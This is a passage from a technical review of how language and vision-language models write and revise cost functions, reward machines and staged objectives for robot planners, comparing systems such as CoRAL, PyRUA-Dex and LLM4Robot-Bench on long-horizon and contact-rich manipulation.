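Sampling planners can partly avoid the restriction. MPPI needs only one number per rollout, so the cost code could count the photographs in a whole rollout. But rollouts don't include photographs taken before the current step, so the software still has to keep a record of them.

A reward machine is one way to organize this memory. It has a small set of machine states, rules for moving between them when certain events happen, and a reward for each move. A labelling function detects these events from the sensor data. For the two doors, the machine would start in "no photograph yet", move to "photograph taken" with a reward, and move to "failed" if the robot took another. Parac and Ardon (2026) explain in *RM-VLM* that history-dependent rewards become Markov again once the policy receives both the machine state and the robot's state. Giving each stage of a task its own cost follows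 the same idea.

The memory also helps a model that judges progress from images. Parac and Ardon had a vision-language model estimate progress on the task "reach a triangle, then reach a circle" from shuffled frames. The rank correlation between its estimates and the true frame order was 0.54, where 1 is a perfect match. It rose to 0.88 when visited objects turned yellow, which made the history visible, and to 0.99 when the software split each episode at the triangle and judged the two parts separately.

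A reward machine has only finitely many states. It can count to three with a state for each number, but it can't count without limit. An instruction to stack as many red blocks as blue ones, however many there are, would need a different kind of memory.

### What a language model can put into a cost

Some requests, such as walking gracefully or handing over a cup politely, are hard to express as cost terms. A language model can suggest stand-ins, like low acceleration and an even rhythm, but a motion can satisfy all of them and still look wrong.

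Other requests are easy to state but involve quantities that the robot doesn't measure. In CoRAL, Cicek and colleagues let the language model use any cost term built from the available state, pose and action variables. If none of those variables records how full a glass is, no cost term can directly reward filling it. The language model could instead reward holding a jug tilted for three seconds, but this works only if the jug contains water and the glass is under the spout.

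The form of the variables also affects how well a reward works. *A Real-to-Sim-to-Real Approach to Robotic Manipulation with VLM-Generated Iterative Keypoint Rewards* (2025) gives a vision-language model marked points on objects in a camera image and asks it for a reward in terms of those points. In tasks such as placing a shoe on a rack, this worked significantly better than using object positions and rotation angles, especially when the model rather than a person wrote the rewards. Both sets of variables can describe where a shoe should go, but the points are probably easier for the model to reason about, since it can place a heel and a toe without working out three angles.

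Language models are fairly good at writing down the order of a task's steps. In *GeoManip* (2025), a vision-language model turns each geometric requirement, first stated in words, into a cost function. The prompt includes worked examples and basic facts of geometry, such as how to rotate a point about an axis. Parac and Ardon had Google's Gemma-4-31B write reward machines for 12 tasks, ten times each. Of the 120 machines, 114 were equivalent to the expert-written reference and the other six were malformed. When the researchers supplied the list of events, all 120 were correct.

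Writing a cost takes more than getting the order right. According to *LEACL* (2026), even human experts find it difficult to balance rewards for intermediate progress against the reward for finishing. If the progress rewards have too much weight, the robot learns to collect them and neglects the task.

### When the goal lies beyond the horizon

Suppose a robot is 1.0 metre from its goal, with a wall in between, and the running cost is the straight-line distance to the goal. If the robot goes around the wall, the cost over the first seven steps is 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2. It then falls by 0.1 a step until the robot reaches the goal at step 19. If the robot stays put, the cost is 1.0 at every step.

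| Horizon | Staying put | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| 14 steps | 14.0 | 14.5 |
| 15 steps | 15.0 | 14.9 |
| 20 steps | 20.0 | 15.5 |

A planner that looks five steps ahead keeps the robot where it is. In the next cycle it solves the same problem with the same numbers, so the robot never leaves. The cost function does express the task, since the detour has the lower total cost over the whole trip, but five steps are too few for the detour's total to drop below that of staying still.

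A horizon of 15 steps or more would fix this example. In VLM-MPC, the vision-language model set the planner's horizon, so it could make such a change. But longer rollouts take more computing time, give the planner more actions to search over, and let errors in the dynamics model build up. The other remedies keep the horizon short and change the cost function.

**Intermediate goals.** Suppose a point at the end of the wall is 0.5 metres from the robot, which can get 0.1 metres closer with each step. If the cost at each step is the distance to this point, the total cost over five steps is 2.5 for staying put and $0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0 = 1.0$ for moving there, so the robot sets off immediately. To choose this point, the language model has to know that there is a wall and where it ends. In the earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, a person supplied this knowledge by typing a correction.

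**Stages with switching conditions.** Once the robot reaches the intermediate point, the cost must change back to the distance to the goal, and the language model must specify the condition for that switch. If the condition is "within 0.05 metres of the point", the switch comes after the fifth step. Over the next five steps, carrying on then has a cost of 5.5 and turning back has a cost of 6.0, so the robot carries on. If the condition is "within 0.15 metres", the switch comes one step earlier. Carrying on then has a cost of 6.0 and turning back has a cost of 5.6, so the robot returns to its starting point and stays there.

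In *Objectives as Policies* (2026), a vision-language model writes whole tasks in this form. Each stage has running and terminal cost terms, which the model chooses from a library, along with weights and completion thresholds. A stage is complete when its terminal terms meet their thresholds, so these terms both guide the robot towards the end of the stage and determine when the stage ends. The prompt in *HybridGen* (2025) separates conditions that must hold at the end of a stage from those that must hold throughout it, such as keeping hold of a teapot's handle.

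Cicek and colleagues found that their language model sometimes wrote ambiguous or incomplete switching conditions, so the robot changed stages too early or too late. These errors occurred in fewer than 10 percent of trials but were more harmful than slightly wrong weights.

For the terminal cost, which applies to the last predicted state, the number of steps left is a better choice here than straight-line distance. It falls from 19 at the start to 14 after five steps of the detour. Straight-line distance, the obvious choice, makes matters worse because it rises from 1.0 to 1.4 over the same five steps.

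It works only if its weight is large enough. At 0.3 per remaining step, the detour costs $6.4 + 4.2 = 10.6$ and staying put costs $5.0 + 5.7 = 10.7$, but the robot still doesn't move, because waiting for two steps and then setting off costs only 10.4. The robot carries out the first action of that plan, which is to wait, and the next cycle gives the same result. Setting off at once has the lowest cost only when the weight is above 0.4. The language model therefore has to estimate the remaining effort, including the way around the wall, and scale it correctly.

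**A learned value function.** The ideal terminal cost is the total remaining cost under the best behaviour, which control engineers call the value of a state. In the example it is 15.5 at the start and 9.1 after five steps of the detour. The five-step planner compares $6.4 + 9.1 = 15.5$ for the detour with $5.0 + 15.5 = 20.5$ for waiting, so waiting is never the better choice. Engineers can train a neural network to estimate this value, so that the language model only has to write the running cost. But the estimates become out of date when the language model revises the cost, because the network was trained on the old one.

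A progress measure written by a language model can serve as a rough value function. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a list of subtasks, a function that determines the current subtask from the state, and a function $\Phi(s)$ that measures overall progress. The training reward at each step is

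$$R_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) + \text{bonus for success}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Zhang and colleagues show that training with this reward is equivalent to training on the success bonus alone with $\Phi$ added to the initial value estimates. A poor $\Phi$ can slow learning down, but it doesn't change which policy is best.

An online planner lacks that protection. Without discounting, the progress terms over a horizon of $T$ steps add up to $\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$, because the intermediate values cancel. Every rollout starts from the same $s_0$, so the planner is in effect using $\Phi$ as a terminal reward. If $\Phi$ measures only straight-line closeness to the goal, the robot stays behind the wall.

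### Results on long tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested their progress rewards on simulated robot arms, with five training runs per method. On two of the harder tasks, taking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, their method succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time, while the comparison methods succeeded less than 15 percent of the time. Those methods included Text2Reward, which writes a reward for the whole task at once, and language-model planning without a detailed reward. This is good evidence for dividing a task up. However, their software works out the current subtask from the present state alone, which is possible only if the state shows what the robot has already done. It would fail for the robot with the camera unless the state recorded that the photograph had been taken.

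In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write reward machines and the code that recognizes their events. In three long grid puzzles that require steps such as fetching keys and opening doors in the right order, their agent earned a near-perfect reward while the comparison methods made no progress. On simulated robot arms, their agent succeeded more often in most tasks than an agent rewarded only at the end.

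Parac and Ardon report success rates for a simulated arm that works with a drawer, a window, two lock buttons and a cube. A vision-language model recognized the events in camera images. The two comparison methods used a vision-language model to score progress or success on the whole task, and the table shows the better one.

| Task | Whole-task scoring | Reward machine | Reward machine with true event labels |
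|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 73% | 98% | 98% |
| Close both and lock them | 10% | 53% | 97% |
| Put cube in drawer | 6% | 87% | 86% |
| Put cube in drawer and open window | 2% | 73% | 72% |

Success at closing and locking was low because the vision-language model was bad at recognizing a closed drawer or window. Parac and Ardon reduced such errors by keeping a probability for each machine state instead of trusting every label. Without these probabilities, success at opening the drawer and window was 59 percent. Experts wrote the machines used to train all these policies, so the table doesn't reflect the mistakes the language model occasionally makes when it writes the machines.

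Stages also helped in CoRAL's cutting-board task, where the robot must push the board before it can pick it up. An expert's single cost function succeeded in none of 10 trials, an expert's staged cost function succeeded in 8, and the language model's cost functions succeeded in 5.

Splitting a task into stages does not always make each stage learnable. *LEACL* reports that reinforcement learning still failed on some short subtasks, such as reaching a drawer and then grasping its handle, so the robot also needs guidance within a stage. *RMTL* (2026) provides this guidance through a reward from a vision-language model that compares camera images with a sentence. When the sentence described only the finished task, the reward was almost flat for most of the motion. Separate sentences for approaching, aligning and grasping produced a reward that rose within each stage, but training also had to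 begin from easier starting positions.

Stages from a language model aren't necessarily the best ones. *GORDON* (2026) learns its rewards from demonstrations and finds the boundaries between subtasks in the learned reward. It averaged 74.4 percent on four long tasks, 35.3 points more than RoboHorizon, which relies on stages generated by a language model. *GORDON* also trains its policies in sequence, so the choice of stages may not explain the whole difference. *Grana* (2026) replaces the written reward with a vision-language model that identifies the unfinished subtask, estimates progress on it and adds credit for the subtasks already done. After training on 200 mostly short tasks, the model could be adapted to five tasks that take several minutes each.

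The clearest figures on how success changes with task length come from systems without a written cost function. In *PACE* (2026), a learned policy that follows a demonstration succeeded in 90.0 percent of attempts at two-step tasks on a real robot and 43.3 percent at four-step tasks. An earlier method fell from 40.0 to 3.44 percent. If a four-step task were simply two two-step tasks in a row, a 90 percent success rate on each would give 81 percent, so the longer tasks were harder than their length alone explains. Confusion between stages is one likely reason. In a simulated task where the robot passes through the same region several times, 56.0 percent of the earlier method's failures came from performing the wrong stage. *PACE*, which remembers its progress, reduced that share to 12.5 percent.

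In *LADDER* (2026), a benchmark for long manipulation tasks, success also fell as the number of subgoals rose from one to five. Having a larger model direct the low-level policy roughly tripled success on tasks with several subgoals. But the vision-language models divided the instructions accurately, and the robots often failed even when the researchers gave them the correct subgoals.

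## Contact-rich and dexterous manipulation

A robot with the correct subgoal can still fail at a contact-rich task, such as sliding a board to the edge of a table or tipping a box up against a wall. Success depends on making and keeping contact and regulating its force. These tasks are hard to optimize even when an expert writes the cost, so a cost written by a language model has to make the search easier as well as describe the goal.

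### Why contact is hard for an optimizer

Suppose a gripper is 10 centimetres from a box, and the cost is the distance from the box to its target. The current plan is to stay still, and random noise moves the gripper towards or away from the box with a standard deviation of 4 centimetres. A rollout reaches the box only if the noise moves the gripper at least 2.5 standard deviations towards it, which happens in about 0.6 percent of rollouts. With 256 rollouts, one or two touch the box on average. With 16, about nine planning cycles in ten contain no contact. As with the drawer in Language to Rewards, moving towards the box then doesn't lower the cost.

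Once contact begins, the cost changes abruptly, and only when the gripper moves in one direction. Moving the gripper forward by a centimetre pushes the box a centimetre, but moving it back leaves the box where it is. Planners such as iLQG approximate the dynamics around the current plan with a linear model. If that model is fitted to the forward push, it predicts that the box will follow the gripper backwards. *Dexterous Contact-Rich Manipulation via the Contact Trust Region* (2025) replaces this approximation with one that accounts for the fact that contact can push but not pull. With it, a laptop processor prepared plans for turning objects in a robot hand in less than 10 minutes.

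The planner also has to work out which parts should touch and when. If each of four fingers can either touch the object or not, there are 16 combinations at every step and about a trillion sequences over ten steps. The controller in *Approximating Global Contact-Implicit MPC via Sampling and Local Complementarity* (Venkatesh, Bianchini and colleagues, 2025) avoids searching them all by sampling possible positions for the end of the arm and predicting the cost of the contact that could follow from each one. The arm can then move through free space to a better starting point before it touches the object.

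Simulating contact also takes a lot of computation. Dierking, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Deployment of Massively Parallel Sampling-Based MPC for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, had a real arm push a T-shaped block to a target position. When the simulator's time step exceeded 0.025 seconds, the simulated objects sank into each other within a single step, and the simulator produced unrealistic forces to separate them. At 0.025 seconds per step, looking one second ahead takes 40 steps per rollout. Even with a fast graphics processor, the planner could replan only 8 to 10 times a second, which limited it to a short horizon.

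MPPI often did not touch the block in these tests, although the cost function included a term for keeping the arm close to it. Predictive sampling made contact readily but overshot. The best results came from a planner that mixes samples near the current plan with samples spread over the whole range of possible actions.

Friction and mass are also difficult because a camera can't measure them. Dierking and colleagues simulated each plan in eight versions of the world with different values, then gave more weight to the versions whose predictions matched how the block moved. This didn't work for mass and friction. Versions with a light block or little friction overshot and accumulated large errors, while versions with a heavy block predicted little movement and could look accurate by accident, so the weights drifted towards heavy blocks and high friction. Varying the distance at which the simulator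 registers contact gave a more useful signal.

### What planners achieve with costs written by people

A simple cost can work well with a suitable search. *DROP* (Li, Culbertson et al., 2024) used a real robot hand to turn a cube to a series of random orientations, each at least 90 degrees from the last. The cost had two terms, one for the cube's rotation error and one for leaving a safe region above the hand, with a high weight on the second to prevent drops. The paper describes the performance as comparable to that of earlier policies trained by reinforcement learning, without the need to train a policy.

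The same approach can also fail completely. In a test in *House of Dextra* (2025), MPPI and a similar planner used 40 rollouts per cycle to rotate a cube in a robot hand. No plan kept the cube in the hand for more than three seconds, and many plans threw it because throwing it earns a rotation reward within a short horizon. *A Tactile-Informed Bi-Level Framework with Complementary Motion-Contact Planning and Tracking* (2025) notes that sampling produces jerky actions and depends on a close match between simulation and reality.

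*ContactKernels* (Kamireddypalli, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) showed how much depends on the search by changing it while keeping the cost the same. A robot arm inserts a peg into a hole. The cost penalizes the peg's tilt and its distance to the hole, and a term for insertion depth switches on once the peg is in line with the hole. The planner uses only 16 rollouts. When the peg hits the rim, the software estimates the contact location using a force sensor at the wrist. The planner then varies its next samples less in the direction that presses into the surface and shifts them towards a correcting movement.

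On the real arm, MPPI with this addition succeeded in 27 of 30 attempts, compared with 16 of 30 for plain MPPI. In simulation, where the researchers deliberately gave the planner the wrong hole position, success rose from 13.5 to 65.6 percent. Most of that gain came from sampling less in the pressing direction, which alone brought success to 59.0 percent. A robot that fails under a language model's cost function may therefore need better samples rather than a better cost function.

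Samples can also come from a trained model. In *Generative Models From and For Sampling-Based MPC*, Brudermüller, Hung and colleagues (2025) ran a sampling planner offline, with a longer horizon than was feasible on the robot, and trained a network on the successful plans. The network then generated some of the samples while a four-legged robot with an arm pushed objects.

Even with better sampling, the user still has to design the cost terms. *PRISM* (Dan, Hurova and colleagues, 2026) plans the motions of two arms together, 10 to 16 times a second, for tasks such as carrying a tray between obstacles. Before each rollout, it corrects the sampled motion to respect limits on the joints' position, speed, acceleration and jerk. Because these limits are hard constraints, only the other terms need weights. The planner was so sensitive to those weights that Dan and colleagues tuned them in advance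 with an automatic search that ran full simulated episodes. The search improved success on all four of their tasks.

A language model could take over designing a planner's cost function. In *Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control for Dexterous Manipulation on a Biomimetic Tendon-Driven Hand*, Hess, Kübler and colleagues (2024) gave a vision-language model a task description and a video of what a physical hand was doing. The model adjusted the planner's cost function step by step, and each revision took less than two minutes.

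### How CoRAL writes and revises a cost

CoRAL, which Cicek and colleagues published in May 2026, has the language model write the whole cost, choose where the robot should touch the object and revise both after failures. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4o in all roles, with separate prompts:

1. A program called FoundationPose tracks the position and orientation of every object, using a camera with depth measurement and 3D models of the objects.
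2. GPT-4o receives a camera image and the objects' names and positions, and estimates each object's mass and friction. These values go into the simulation that the planner uses for its rollouts.
3. GPT-4o writes the MPPI cost as a Python function, with stages if the task needs them.
4. For each object, GPT-4o names one to three small surface regions where contact looks promising. The software samples points in these regions and adds a cost term that attracts the gripper to one of them.
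5. MPPI plans with 256 rollouts of 32 steps each.
6. After a set number of failed attempts, GPT-4o receives a record of what happened and revises the cost, the contact region, or its estimates of mass and friction.

When the robot succeeds, a memory stores the cost and the contact region, and the software can reuse them for similar tasks.

The attraction in step 4 gives the planner the direction that was missing in the example of the gripper and the box. The cost that GPT-4o wrote for pushing a cutting board to the table's edge and then picking it up shows how this works. While the robot is pushing, the main part of the cost is

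$$c = 12\,d + 22\,[\text{no contact}] - 18\,h + 10\,s + 8\,\theta$$

where $d$ is the gripper's distance from the push point in metres, $h$ the share of the desired overhang that the board has reached, $s$ its sideways drift in metres and $\theta$ its rotation in radians. If no rollout touches the board, the contact term is the same for all of them, and the first term alone favours those that bring the gripper closer. Each centimetre saves 0.12 per step. A rollout that does touch the board saves another 22 in every step with contact. As the handle begins to hang over the edge and the board comes to rest, a smooth switch fades these terms out and brings in others for aligning the gripper and lifting.

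Two terms in this function can appear to do something but have no effect. The code adds 0.01 for each step that has passed, to encourage speed, but that number is the same for every rollout in a cycle, so it doesn't change which one is best. The code also assumes that the gripper is in contact if the simulator supplies no contact variable, in which case the large contact penalty would disappear without an error message.

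CoRAL also compensates for MPPI's sensitivity to the overall scale of the cost. In every cycle, it computes the effective sample size $1/\sum_k w_k^2$, which is 1 if a single rollout has all the weight and 256 if all have the same weight. It then adjusts the temperature until this number is about 51, or 20 percent of the rollouts. Multiplying the whole cost by ten therefore raises the temperature tenfold and leaves the motion unchanged, but the adjustment doesn't correct wrong proportions between the cost terms.

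### Results in simulation

Cicek and colleagues tested CoRAL on six tasks with a simulated Franka arm, running 10 trials of each and varying the objects' positions, masses and friction. Two tasks were ordinary picking and placing, and most methods did well on them. The other four depended on contact: pushing a cutting board and picking it up, pushing with a constant force, flipping a box, and flipping a box using a wall. The table gives successes out of 10 on those four, with totals summed from the published results.

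| Method | Push and pick board | Constant force | Flip box | Flip with wall | Total of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's staged cost | 8 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 37 |
| CoRAL | 5 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 30 |
| CoRAL without memory | 2 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 23 |
| Expert's single cost | 0 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 21 |
| CoRAL without revision | 0 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| Language to Rewards | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| π0.5 (learned policy) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
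| OpenVLA-OFT (learned policy) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The lead over the other automatic methods is too large to be chance, but the comparison isn't entirely even. Cicek and colleagues ran their own version of Language to Rewards and don't list the reward terms it could use. The two learned policies, which map images and instructions directly to movements, ran with published weights from a benchmark of household tasks. They weren't trained on these four tasks, so their scores are weak evidence of what they could learn.

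CoRAL's prompts also give GPT-4o a good deal of help. The prompt for writing costs calls for contact incentives, drift penalties and force terms whenever a task involves "pushing, flipping, using a wall", and for subgoals with a smooth switch between them when a task has several phases. The instruction for the cutting board tells the robot to push until the handle is off the table and then pick the board up, so the person had already divided the task into stages. GPT-4o turned all of this into working code, but it didn't have to discover the strategy.

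### Structure, revision and the contact region

As baselines for each task, an expert wrote and tuned one cost function for the whole motion, and then a version with separate costs for each phase. On the wall flip, the single cost succeeded 3 times in 10 and the staged version 9 times, and the gap on the cutting board was similar. On these two tasks, careful tuning couldn't make up for the lack of separate phases. A single cost was nearly enough for the constant push and the plain box flip, with 9 successes on each.

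CoRAL did better than the expert's single cost because GPT-4o could write costs with stages, but GPT-4o's first drafts did much worse than the experts' costs, which also ran without revision. Without revision, CoRAL succeeded in 12 of 40 attempts, hardly more than Language to Rewards. On picking and placing among clutter, it succeeded 3 times without revision, while Language to Rewards succeeded 9 times. GPT-4o needed feedback from failed attempts to get close to expert results.

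With memory, trials after a success can start from the stored solution, so the 10 trials aren't independent, and one early success may lead to several more. The 23 of 40 successes without memory are a better guide to performance on a task the robot has never done.

Small samples limit any comparison within a single task. On the wall flip, CoRAL succeeded 7 times and the expert's single cost succeeded 3 times. That gap could easily be luck, since two equally good methods would differ by at least that much about 18 percent of the time. The two expert costs succeeded 9 and 3 times, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time.

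Cicek and colleagues also removed the contact region from the wall flip, so that MPPI had to find useful contact points by itself. The gripper then wandered through the workspace and needed 199 control steps and a 3.69-metre path. With the region, it went straight to the right corner of the box and finished in 32 steps over 1.33 metres. They report one figure per variant and no success rates. In the main results, CoRAL without revision still had its contact regions but completed only 2 of 10 wall flips. A good contact point makes the search much shorter, but the robot also needs a cost that rewards the right motion after contact.

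The region affects only the cost, so MPPI draws its random samples as before and favours those that approach the chosen point. Kamireddypalli and colleagues instead change the samples, based on contact the robot has already sensed. The two methods could work together, with a language model choosing where to touch first and the force sensor guiding the correction.

### Wrong guesses about mass, friction and position

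To test whether GPT-4o could revise wrong physical estimates, Cicek and colleagues initially gave the planner a mass of 2.0 kilograms and a friction coefficient of 0.9 for a cutting board, when the true values were 0.25 kilograms and 0.5. The board in the planner's simulation therefore resisted a slow push with about 18 newtons, while the actual board resisted with about 1.2. After several revisions, GPT-4o's estimates of both values were close to the true ones, and the correction also worked on the real arm.

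This seems to conflict with Dierking and colleagues' failure to learn mass and friction during execution, but they compared predictions over a fraction of a second, while GPT-4o looks at the record of failed attempts. Still, the resistance to a slow push depends on mass multiplied by friction, so a heavy, slippery board and a light, rough one can resist equally. GPT-4o's knowledge of how much a cutting board weighs may have helped it separate mass from friction.

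GPT-4o's starting estimates were also poor in ordinary trials. Across 100 random boards weighing 0.4 to 0.8 kilograms, with friction between 0.3 and 0.6, its average errors were 0.29 kilograms for mass and 0.14 for friction. Someone who knew these ranges and always guessed the middle would have been off by only 0.10 kilograms and 0.075 on average. Four rounds of revision reduced GPT-4o's errors to 0.11 kilograms and 0.06, about the same as always guessing the middle.

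Precise estimates of mass and friction don't seem to matter much for the cutting-board task. The robot succeeded in 5 of 10 trials with either the revised estimates or the true values. With the true position of the board instead, it succeeded in 7, and with all the true values in 8. The position tracker was usually accurate to within 5 millimetres, but it briefly lost the board when the gripper covered it, which is when the planner most needs the position. When Cicek and colleagues removed the tracker and had GPT-4o estimate positions from the image, CoRAL failed every trial of all six tasks.

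The published tables give two results for the cutting board without revision, and they describe different variants. The main comparison, with 0 successes in 10 trials, switches off all revision, including changes to the cost and the contact region. The test of physical estimates, with 2 successes in 10, mentions only the physical parameters in its label, so GPT-4o could presumably still rewrite the cost there. With so few trials, the difference could also be chance.

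### Faulty weights and stage conditions

GPT-4o sometimes gave one term a weight 1,000 times larger than another's, and MPPI then effectively ignored the term with the smaller weight. Cicek and colleagues responded by prompting GPT-4o to justify the importance of each term and to keep the weights roughly between 0.1 and 10, but the software does not check that it does. In the cutting-board cost above, the weights on the main terms range from 8 to 32, and the weight on control effort is 0.001.

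For the cutting board, one of the faulty stage conditions mentioned earlier started the picking stage as soon as the board's edge was slightly past the edge of the table. That can be true when only a corner sticks out and there is nothing to grip. A better condition requires the handle to stick out far enough and the board to have stopped sliding.

Both kinds of error show up in the record, for example as a cost that stays high or a board that isn't where the current stage needs it to be, and GPT-4o can use this information in its revisions. After repeated failures on the wall flip, it attributed them to a cost that put too little weight on the box's orientation and on contact with the wall, and it raised both weights. Its prompt contained the failing code, along with the object positions and costs from the last five steps. A record that short may not include the moment when the robot changed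 stages too early.

### On the real arm

Cicek and colleagues then ran all six tasks on a physical Franka arm, again 10 times each and without further tuning. CoRAL succeeded in all 20 pick-and-place trials and in 26 of the 40 contact trials: 4 with the cutting board, 9 with the constant push, 7 with the box flip and 6 with the wall flip. In the constant push, the arm kept the force close to its target of about 5 newtons despite a noisy sensor.

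These results are close to those in simulation, but perception was easier because the physical setup tracked the objects with six motion-capture cameras instead of FoundationPose. The real-arm trials therefore avoided the perception weakness that caused the most failures on the simulated cutting board. None of the baselines ran on the real arm, so the comparison with Language to Rewards and the expert costs comes only from simulation.

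## Costs compared with direct commands, control code and learned policies

A language model can command a robot without writing a cost. It can order one movement at a time and look at the camera images after each, or it can write a program that controls the robot without further help. In 2023, Yu and colleagues gave four reasons for using a reward function in Language to Rewards:

1. People's instructions usually describe outcomes, as reward functions do.
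2. Language models know little about the low-level commands of any particular robot.
3. Reward terms are modular, so a few simple ones can describe complex behaviour, and a user can change them step by step.
4. An optimizer that replans constantly copes with uncertainty, and the user sees each correction take effect.

Of the four claims, the one about what language models know was the most likely to become outdated, because the other three concern instructions, formulas and optimizers.

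### Instructions that describe more than an outcome

Many instructions describe outcomes. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 16 household tasks, such as hanging a hat on a rack or putting a marker in a cup. But some of its instructions also specify what must happen on the way. In one task, the robot has to pull a drawer out another 5 centimetres and then push it back to where it was. A cost on the drawer's final position is already zero before the robot moves, so a planner would leave the drawer alone. In another, the robot has to turn a stack of books through a full circle while pushing it across the table, so the books end up facing the way they started. Both tasks need a cost with stages or a memory.

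Even instructions that describe only an outcome don't favour a reward function over the alternatives, since Astra worked out the movements itself from the same sentences.

### Commanding one movement at a time

In LLM4Robot-Bench, Astra controlled two six-joint arms with two-finger grippers, both in simulation and on real hardware. Before each decision, it received images from three cameras, the positions of the arms and the result of its last command. It had no depth images, force measurements or demonstrations of the tasks. In simulation, it chose a target position, orientation and finger opening for each gripper, and a conventional planner, cuRobo, computed collision-free paths. On the real arms, it sent commands for short movements through a control service.

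Each task had three attempts in each environment:

| What the task requires | Simulation | Real arms |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a grasp and aligning an object | 10 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Also regulating force during a lasting contact | 10 of 21 | 10 of 21 |
| Also changing the contact along the way | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Astra completed four of the five alignment tasks in every real attempt, including lining up a charger with a socket. It never hung the hat, because it could lift the hat but not line up the opening with the branch of the rack. It poured marbles from cup to cup every time, but never pulled the cap off a marker or lifted a piece of jelly. All 12 real attempts at the four tasks in the hardest group failed, though it sometimes turned a bottle cap without getting it off. The true success rate in that group could still be as high as about 22 percent, even if all four tasks were equally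 hard.

Astra is clearly fairly good at choosing where a gripper should go, so the 2023 claim no longer holds for positions. It was not asked for motor torques. Its weakness in regulating force may come partly from the interface, since the gripper command sets a width instead of a force and the arms had no force sensors. Yu, Meng and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of the model, the sensing and the hardware.

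In *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (He, Xie and colleagues, 2026), Astra controlled a two-armed mobile robot at a lower level, writing short programs that set joint angles and wheel speeds. The robot had to drive to an elevator and press the call button. All 30 simulated trials from the standard starting point succeeded, but Astra took 1,025 seconds on average when it had only the list of commands and joint limits.

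Adding a text description of the robot didn't help (1,160 seconds). Files with the exact geometry of the robot and its cameras cut the time to 437 seconds, because Astra could write code to calculate where a given set of joint angles would put the gripper. Without the geometry files, a recording of one successful attempt, with images, commands and joint angles, cut the time to 321 seconds.

The same approach succeeded in all 12 trials on a real robot in another lobby. He and colleagues counted a trial as a success when an operator confirmed that the gripper had touched the button, because the real button was stiff. The average time fell from 740 to 348 seconds when Astra had the geometry files from the simulation.

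Low-level commands depend on the particular robot, as Yu and colleagues noted, but a model that can read files and write code can learn the relevant facts about that robot during the task.

### Programs written in advance

Astra can also do its reasoning before the robot starts a task. In *PyRUA-Dex*, Ruan, Lv and colleagues (2026) had it develop control programs for pairs of robot hands in two phases. First, eight copies of the model explored a task in simulation, shared what worked and combined it into one program. Then a single copy tested the program on up to 1,500 random layouts and repaired the step that failed most often. The finished program ran without a language model. It located objects with calibrated cameras and an image-segmentation model, and checked its grip using touch sensors and joint positions.

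On Bench2Dex, a benchmark of 26 two-handed tasks, the programs succeeded in 60.6 percent of attempts, compared with 58.6 percent for the best policy trained on human demonstrations. The programs did better on 15 tasks and the trained policies on 11. The programs were strongest where precise positions and timing matter, such as playing a melody on a piano (99.5 percent, compared with 32.0 percent for the best trained policy). They were weakest at tasks that need continuous control of force and slip, and on three tasks they almost never succeeded. On a second benchmark, DexJoCo, the programs succeeded in 81.0 percent of attempts under the hardest conditions, compared with 40.3 percent for the best trained policy.

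Ruan and colleagues also compared the programs with Astra controlling the hands directly. On the hardest version of Bench2Dex, the programs succeeded in 61.5 percent of attempts and direct control in 25.6 percent. Direct control matched the programs only when Astra had ten times as many control steps, which took 33.7 million tokens (units of text that the model reads or writes) per attempt. On DexJoCo, the programs succeeded in 81.0 percent of attempts and direct control in 78.2 percent, or 87.3 percent with ten times the steps.

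Developing a program takes a median of 427 million tokens for the first phase and 214 million for the second, plus about 36 hours of agent time. Letting the model control the robot directly takes 33.7 million tokens per attempt, so direct control uses fewer tokens for a one-time request, and developing a program uses fewer after about 19 attempts.

### Combining terms and combining steps

Reward terms are easy to add together, but the motions they produce don't combine as simply. The car on the ramp crashed with its risk weight at the normal level, so an engineer can't predict a term's effect in the sum by testing it alone.

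Programs are modular too. Ruan and colleagues gave each program one function per stage of the task, and each function reports whether its stage succeeded. Astra could run one stage on its own or combine functions from different copies of the model. If every attempt that completes all the stages counts as a success, the overall success rate is the product of the rates for the stages:

$$\text{success rate} = r_1 \times r_2 \times \dots \times r_K$$

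Here $r_k$ is the share of attempts that complete stage $k$ among those that reached it. If each of five stages succeeds 80 percent of the time, the overall success rate is 33 percent. If four stages succeed 90 percent of the time and one succeeds 40 percent of the time, the overall rate is 26 percent. Raising the weak stage to 50 percent brings the overall rate to 33 percent, while raising one of the others to 100 percent brings it to 29 percent. The second phase therefore works on the weakest stage first, and it increased the average success rate on Bench2Dex from 44.6 to 60.6 percent.

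The terms of a cost function all act at once, so they don't allow such a calculation. It is possible when the cost function has stages and the software records the stage at which each attempt fails.

### Setting weights by numerical search

If the difficulty lies in how the terms interact, an engineer can measure the result of different weights instead of asking a language model for a judgment. Dan and colleagues did this for PRISM, their planner for two arms, with Bayesian optimization, a search method for cases in which each trial is expensive. Their cost for carrying a tray has eleven terms, including collisions, the distance between the grippers and the tray's distance from its goal. The search works like this:

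1. A statistical model predicts, from the trials so far, how well any set of weights will do and how uncertain that prediction is.
2. The software picks the set with the largest expected improvement over the best result so far.
3. The simulated robot attempts the whole task with these weights, starting from random positions.
4. The software adds up penalties for collisions, poor coordination between the arms and the final position error, plus a large penalty if the robot failed.
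5. The result updates the statistical model, and the next trial begins.

At the end, the software keeps the weights with the lowest penalty. The published algorithm tests each set of weights only once, so a mediocre set could get the lowest penalty because its starting position was easy. Repeating the test for the best few sets would reduce that risk.

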